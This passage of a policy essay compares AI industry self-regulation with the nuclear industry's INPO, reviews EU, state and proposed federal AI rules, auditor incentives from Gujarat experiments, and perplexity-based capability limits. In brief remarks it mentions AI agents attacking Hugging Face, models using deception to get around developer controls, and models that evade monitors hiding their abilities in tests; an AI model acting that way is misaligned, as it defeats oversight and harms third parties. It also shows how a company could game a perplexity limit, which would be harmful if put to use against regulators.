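INPO could also afford good inspectors. It had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which government agencies often can't do. This is a serious argument for having an industry body do some of the checking in any highly technical field.

### How strong is the nuclear evidence?

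American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. They also had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Utility executives gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) much of the credit.

The evidence on INPO is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care because every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no similar non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this difficulty for concentrated industries generally. The NRC's work and decades of operating experience must also explain some of the improvement. A reactor that runs more of the time isn't necessarily safer, although a badly managed one does tend to break down.

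The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that some of INPO's inspections lacked rigour and that the industry pays for them. The secrecy is also a problem, because people living near a plant graded 4 don't learn its grade. They can look up the NRC's public ratings, but the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the highest of its five categories for 2025, according to NucNet. Only about 40 percent of INPO's grades were 1s when the oil spill commission reported. The two scales measure different things, but the contrast suggests that executives may learn more from the private grades about how they compare with their peers.

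The partnership has lasted. In May 2026 the government published the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a section that INPO wrote.

### When an industry can police itself

Another accident at any nuclear plant could ruin every nuclear utility, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. Utilities could see how well their peers' plants performed. Poor performance cost money and sometimes ended careers, and a public regulator could step in when persuasion failed. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and the law made their emissions public, but Responsible Care had no effective penalty and no regulator backing its codes.

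In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes draw on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and on clear, impartial checks.

Safety standards can end up too weak when the body that writes them also lobbies for the industry. In offshore oil, the American Petroleum Institute wrote standards that the government often adopted as regulations, while lobbying against stricter rules. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning whatever nearly every company could already achieve. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences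 in safety culture and regulation.

### The AI industry's joint promises

AI companies have made several joint promises, but none created a body like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It brings companies, universities and campaign groups together to write non-binding recommendations. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership was changing the companies' attitudes.

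Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members exchange safety methods and information about threats, much as nuclear utilities share lessons through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But the forum does not send inspectors into its members' laboratories or publish grades. The nuclear utilities "ceded significant authorities" to INPO, according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, the abstract of a talk by a former head of INPO.

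Governments arranged two other sets of voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The original text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched the most powerful existing one.

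At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, which they based on the wording of the eight commitments. For example, the commitment on model security became three questions: whether the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits staff access to the weights. A company got a point if its own public documents from before the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

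The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This is only limited evidence in the forum's favor, because its members are large companies that probably publish more than the others anyway.

Model security was the weakest area, with an average of 17 percent, or 8 of the 48 available points. Eleven companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking companies with very different businesses to make the same promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. It may have excellent security that it doesn't want to describe to potential thieves.

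High scores can mislead too. OpenAI's result covers 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The researchers did not use news reports or leaks, so claims that OpenAI had given Superalignment too little computing power could not reduce its score. They had a fair reason for this rule, because it let them judge every company on the same kind of evidence, but it also gave companies considerable control over their own results.

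The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in 2022 would get the same point as one that started because of its promise. The White House had set up no monitoring. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did for each promise, partly to show which actions resulted from the commitments.

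### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes a broader approach. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The scores run from 0 to 4.3, as in American universities:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
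| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The experts thought even the leading companies' efforts were badly inadequate.

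They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative. All four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't control. They may not have technically broken that promise, because each can argue that its risks remain below the thresholds it set for itself, but this is little evidence that the risks are low.

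Four of the index's indicators use benchmark tests of how models behave, and the experts also considered lawsuits and military use. But most of the evidence comes from what companies publish or write in reply to the institute's survey, which only five of the nine companies answered. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

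The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI. Two indicators in the index it publishes are whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute. This could affect a close result, but it can hardly explain the gap between Mistral's score of 0.33 and Anthropic's 2.66.

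The more important weakness is that outsiders can't grade what they haven't seen. Anthropic came first in July, partly for its openness, but METR later formed a lower opinion of the company's monitoring after seeing unpublished examples. INPO inspectors, by contrast, spend two weeks on site before giving a grade.

### How AI compares with nuclear power

The chairman of American Electric Power said of the nuclear utilities, "The industry knows we sink or swim together." AI companies have much less reason to feel this way. Government regulation limited competition between utilities, so they had little to gain from each other's troubles, but a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can easily switch to Gemini. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training while its competitors were free to continue. After Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, eight other companies agreed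 to the terms it had refused.

A large enough AI disaster could link the companies' fates more closely. Responsible Care and INPO both began only after an accident had frightened the public. INPO followed Three Mile Island, which was fairly mild, and Responsible Care followed the catastrophe at Bhopal. AI companies can't choose how severe an accident in their own industry will be.

Performance is also harder to measure in AI. Inspectors can count a reactor's emergency shutdowns, and chemical plants have to report their emissions, which researchers used to show that Responsible Care had disappointing results. AI has no equally good measure of whether a model is secretly misaligned or whether a laboratory would notice. METR's inspectors inside Anthropic are the closest equivalent to an INPO visit, but they cover only one company and are there at its invitation.

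Companies also face little penalty for breaking a joint promise. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published safety framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral had also signed, and the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. The most visible consequence for either company was a poor grade from a campaign group.

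The United States does not have an AI regulator like the NRC. The Commerce Department still used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release. But such an emergency order doesn't give companies a standard to meet or provide inspectors who know their systems well. It also can't directly control laboratories in China or France, whereas all of INPO's members answered to the NRC.

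AI has one advantage in that it has only a few leading developers. Nine companies should find it easier to agree on inspections than 26 utilities did. They would need some protection from antitrust law, which can restrict how competitors punish each other, and they would have to let inspectors see valuable secrets. Oil companies had the same worries about copying INPO, partly because their technology varied and changed more than nuclear technology did, and AI changes even faster.

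The Frontier Model Forum could start by grading its members in private, with their chief executives present. Embarrassment might lead some of them to improve. But a company that disliked its grade could leave the forum and keep its customers, its insurance and its right to train models. A utility that left INPO would still have been regulated by the NRC.

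## Laws, auditors and technical standards set outside the companies

AI companies have no regulator like the NRC, but they face some outside rules. The European Union and California have laws in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and members of Congress have proposed several more.

People may call a rule "independent" because outsiders wrote it, because outsiders check whether the company follows it, or because outsiders can punish a breach. A rule may meet only some of these criteria. Suppose a company promises to test every model for biological risks, runs the tests itself and reports that all its models passed. If a state's attorney general can sue over a missed test, the punishment is independent, but the company still chose the tests and judged the results.

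### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, which customers can use for many tasks. The chapter, which began to apply in August 2025, requires developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train is in this group.

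The European Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

So the EU can independently check companies and punish them. It is harder to say who wrote the rule, because the Act sets no limit on acceptable systemic risk. The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, including the companies. A company that signs the safety chapter must write its own framework, decide what level of risk it will accept, and justify that decision. The Code names four risks that every framework must cover. It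 also calls for outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

A developer that follows the Code therefore still sets its own danger thresholds, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their voluntary frameworks, but under the Code an official can reject a weak justification. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

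For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act relies on technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the law, so the people who draft the standard decide much of what the law means in practice. They sit on a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society.

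An industry majority among the people drafting a standard isn't necessarily sinister, since engineers at these companies know how the systems work and their employers compete with one another. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a small charity usually can't pay somebody to attend them, as Microsoft can.

The committee also missed its original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, partly because the standards weren't ready. When a law depends on a committee staffed mostly by industry, the committee's delays give industry more time, even if nobody stalls on purpose.

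### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency, usually within 15 days, and may not punish certain employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

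New York's RAISE Act, in its amended form, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. When both laws were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that they both emphasized making companies publish safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on requiring companies to write and publish such documents.

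Both states leave the content of the safety rules almost entirely to the companies. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, as long as it explained why. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals also looks compatible with the law, because a company that uses an exception in its framework is still following the framework.

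Such laws even give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because specific promises are more useful but carry more legal risk. Suppose one company promises to "keep biological filters on for all users" and another promises to "maintain safeguards appropriate to the risk". If both switch their filters off for contractors for 11 months, as Anthropic did, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it kept its promise because contractors pose little risk.

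The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty equals about ten and a half minutes of sales for a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum penalty for the same developer would be $1.5 billion.

The state laws are still an improvement on voluntary commitments. They make promises that companies published in blog posts legally binding, and require companies to tell officials about some failures that would otherwise stay secret. Which failures companies must report depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws include cases in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, and that a federal draft in June 2026 left these out. Regulators should want to hear about such deception even when nobody is hurt, because it is a warning sign.

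### The bills before Congress

That 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a basis in statute. It might also have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping override of state laws.

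By December 2026 the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table lists them alongside the existing laws.

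| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who writes the safety rule | Who checks | Who punishes or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Legislators set broad duties; companies set risk thresholds | Company, with the AI Office able to test | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Independent experts; companies set risk thresholds | AI Office and some outside evaluators | No separate penalty |
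| EU standards for high-risk systems | Late | Committee with an industry majority | In most cases the company itself | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Company | No routine outside check | Attorney general, through the courts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Company | New state office | Attorney general, through the courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No binding federal standards | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
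| MONITOR Act | Bill | Commerce Department, through licensing | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department and the courts |

Only the SAFE AI Act would put all three jobs clearly outside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of the developer's research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

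The draft's worst feature is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The draft has one Republican backer, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. Even with Democrats controlling Congress from January, any bill has to get past a president whose administration prefers what Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, calls a "light-touch approach". Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes that the threat of a veto will produce modest rules.

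### The Gujarat audit experiment

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills depend on private organisations to check companies. The best evidence on when such checks can be trusted comes from factories in India.

In the state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

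Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so their pay didn't depend on keeping the plant happy. Engineers then returned to some of the plants unannounced and repeated the measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

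The researchers also did back-checks on plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the true figure was 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that they chose the numbers to show compliance.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a dirty plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more honestly at the plants that weren't paying them. Since their skill and character were the same at both kinds of plant, this is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports.

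The plants under the new system also polluted less, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest reports put these plants at risk, because the regulator could close a plant that went far over the limit.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so people designing other systems can't tell from it how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, or back-checks alone might have been enough.

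Gujarat's auditors hid problems to keep their clients. This supports Sergey Brin's worry that outside reviewers have distorted incentives, although he feared they would exaggerate problems to look brave.

### Designing audits for AI companies

Who chooses a company's auditor therefore matters at least as much as whether the company has one. The White House's SI Force, a group dealing with the most advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This will bring more outsiders into the laboratories, but if the developers choose and pay them, it will repeat the old Gujarat system.

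Proposals for accredited auditors go further. Under the bipartisan bill discussed in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would owe $1 million per violation. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, argues in a press release published by Capitol Releases that technology moves faster than any law and that government should rely on "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

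Competition among verifiers helps if they compete to find problems. Gujarat's auditors also worked in a competitive market, but they competed to sell passing grades. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, which might help, but an auditor's leniency could then go unnoticed until a catastrophe. A licence is more useful if CAISI regularly repeats some of the tests and withdraws licences from auditors whose results don't hold up. If CAISI repeats a fifth of the tests, it can deter false reports only if being caught costs an auditor more than five times what a false report earns.

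CAISI could assign auditors from a licensed pool and pay them through a levy on all large developers. The companies would still provide the money, but they couldn't withhold it from an auditor who criticized them. With a legal right of access, evaluators such as METR would also no longer need a company's permission.

Other parts of the Gujarat system will be harder to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team could similarly repeat a test of whether a model can find software flaws. But hidden misalignment has no settled measure, so two honest teams could disagree, and a back-check wouldn't show which was wrong. There are also few qualified auditors, and many of them used to work for the companies they would examine or hope to work there later.

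Companies also have a fair concern about secrecy. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. Random assignment increases that risk because the same auditor might examine Anthropic one year and OpenAI the next. Confidentiality rules would help, and a government evaluator at least has no other clients.

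The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that relies on private assessors. It suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Private verifiers make more sense if thousands of companies eventually need audits.

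### What Hassabis, Amodei and Altman want

The leaders of the main AI companies now say they want outside limits too. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the industry would fund the watchdog and independent experts would hold most of the board seats.

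At first, companies would voluntarily give the watchdog their models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests were shown to work, all models, wherever they came from, would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

Industry funding needn't compromise the watchdog if the fees are compulsory. Brokers who dislike a FINRA ruling, for example, must still pay its fees. During the voluntary stage, though, a company could stop sharing its models after a bad result, and Hassabis gave no date for that stage to end. He wanted the body to be running by the end of 2026. It would be a big improvement on the independent minority of board members that DeepMind had discussed with Google.

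Dario Amodei prefers legislation backed by a government agency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and a wider power to slow frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not take the lead in AI.

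In his proposal, Amodei says that states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas, and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These are meaningful concessions from the head of a company that could be sued. He had also admitted in September that even in reports hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

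Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also reports that the limits would rise over time. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

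That criticism is too harsh, because a limit that rises only after a company has met a demanding condition can still restrain the company. Whether it does depends on the condition and on who decides that the company has met it. If OpenAI decides this itself, the new limits will work much like the thresholds in its existing framework.

### Choosing a yardstick: perplexity

A limit on how capable AI may become requires a measure of capability. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare their models' capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

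A tester calculates perplexity by giving the model text it hasn't seen and recording the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Models work with fragments of words, called tokens.) The "loss" is the average of −ln(*p*) for these probabilities, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid training a model whose perplexity falls below some number.

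Perplexity has some advantages as a yardstick. Developers measure it anyway, and a model can't get a perfect score on it, as it can on an exam. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements, although they help competitors see how well the company is doing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures in return, and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

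The most damaging objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models with one another on a general scale of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, though their scores differed by 22 points.

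Kaplan also thinks that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model much weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose a model must have a perplexity of at least 4.5, and a company's model scores 4. The company retrains it to give any word containing a Z a probability of one in a billion. If such words make up one in a hundred of the test text, the measured perplexity rises to about 4.85 and the model passes. It can still write software or plan a cyberattack well, though some of its spelling will be odd.

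An inspector would notice that trick, but subtler choices of training data could have a similar effect. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

Kaplan also worries that companies that can't do more pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit might therefore slow progress a little and make the models more dangerous.

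Pachocki had acknowledged some of these difficulties himself. Larsen and colleagues list four that he named, including that companies are hard to compare and that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Some unpredictability in text is permanent, since no model can predict with certainty which card a character will draw. If the lowest possible perplexity were 3, a drop from 3.2 to 3.1 would look tiny but would be half of the improvement still possible.

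Existing laws have a related weakness. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were largely assuming that more pretraining was the way to make AI more capable. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's of 10^26 reflect that assumption. California's law at least counts the computing used for later reinforcement learning, but a company with a more efficient method can still build a stronger model with fewer operations.

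Kaplan would add measures of how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they aren't easy to apply. A company can measure a finished model only after training it, and a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding its abilities in a test. How much a model speeds up research is especially hard to determine, as Anthropic's survey of its own staff and its later change to the threshold showed.

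Both scientists also work for companies that would be subject to the limit, and those companies could gain from a measure that made rivals look more dangerous. Nothing suggests that either scientist chose a measure for this reason, and publishing their data was generous. Still, it would be better for an outside body to choose several measures, keep some of the test material secret and change it regularly.

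### Expertise and speed

An outside agency that had to test every frontier model before launch would need enough expert staff to do it competently. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An agency with too few experts would either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

Hassabis's plan would have the industry pay for experts, as the nuclear utilities did with INPO. Embedded evaluators also help, because they can learn from a company's engineers instead of reconstructing everything from documents. A small state agency needs to ask good questions and be able to reject bad answers, but it doesn't need to match a laboratory's research.

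In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance barely improved. The regulator's inspectors had already been visiting the plants they suspected of the worst pollution, so the extra visits mostly reached plants where there was less to find. An AI agency will probably do better with a few experienced people who can decide where to look than with a large staff following a checklist.

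The more serious practical objection is that law is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Europe's late standards and the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait support the comparison.

Legislatures can move quickly, though. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft it came from, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as surprisingly fast. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one. It would be better for Congress to set the rules that change slowly, such as who may inspect a laboratory and who can halt a release, and let an agency update the tests. Companies haven't always updated their own rules quickly either. OpenAI was still relying largely on ideas from 2023 when its agents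 attacked Hugging Face.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a rule-maker comes to serve the industry it regulates. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also says the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse the company of regulatory capture.

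It is reasonable to suspect that leading AI companies would benefit from the rules they call for. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but a third of revenue for one that brings in $60 million. A rule that slows everyone down can therefore also protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

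How well the charge fits depends on the details of each rule. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it largely spares smaller companies the paperwork. The June federal draft set the figure at $50 million, so it would have reached a company like the smaller one in the example. Amodei's waiting period would hold back the company with the strongest model most, so it seems a poor way for a leading company to protect itself. Many people with nothing to gain commercially want stricter rules than he does. In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others in asking senators for standards set by "the government, not AI companies", with mandatory independent audits.

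When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him to go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, 2026, *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, likewise said that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. But because of the replacement effect, a company that slows down alone hurts itself and does little for the public. And if the fear is that companies will have too much influence over the rules, letting them write all the rules would make that worse.

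Karpf shares Sacks's distrust of Amodei but concludes the opposite, that the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself. His conclusion seems to follow better from that distrust. Capture is a good reason to keep companies from dominating standards committees, limit their seats on any watchdog's board, and stop auditors from choosing their clients.

### Political misuse

A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block it for other reasons. The Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop its limits showed that officials will use security powers in a contract dispute. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models with no established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners vetted by the government.

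A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would make this power permanent. An administration could hold back a chatbot for criticising the president and give concern about hacking as the reason.

But as those cases show, an administration can already do much of this without a new law, and the absence of written rules makes it easier. A statute could require the agency to judge models only against published safety tests, explain any refusal in writing and allow a quick appeal. The board Hassabis proposes, with a majority of independent members, would make the testers somewhat more independent of the White House, though he also wants the body to answer to the government. Courts are less dependable protection, since two of them reached opposite results on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

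Congress could also let a company release its model if the agency hasn't objected within a set period, say 60 days. That would stop officials from punishing a company by delaying its release indefinitely. But it would also let an untested model through whenever the agency was short of staff, so the deadline would be safe only if Congress paid for enough testers to meet it.
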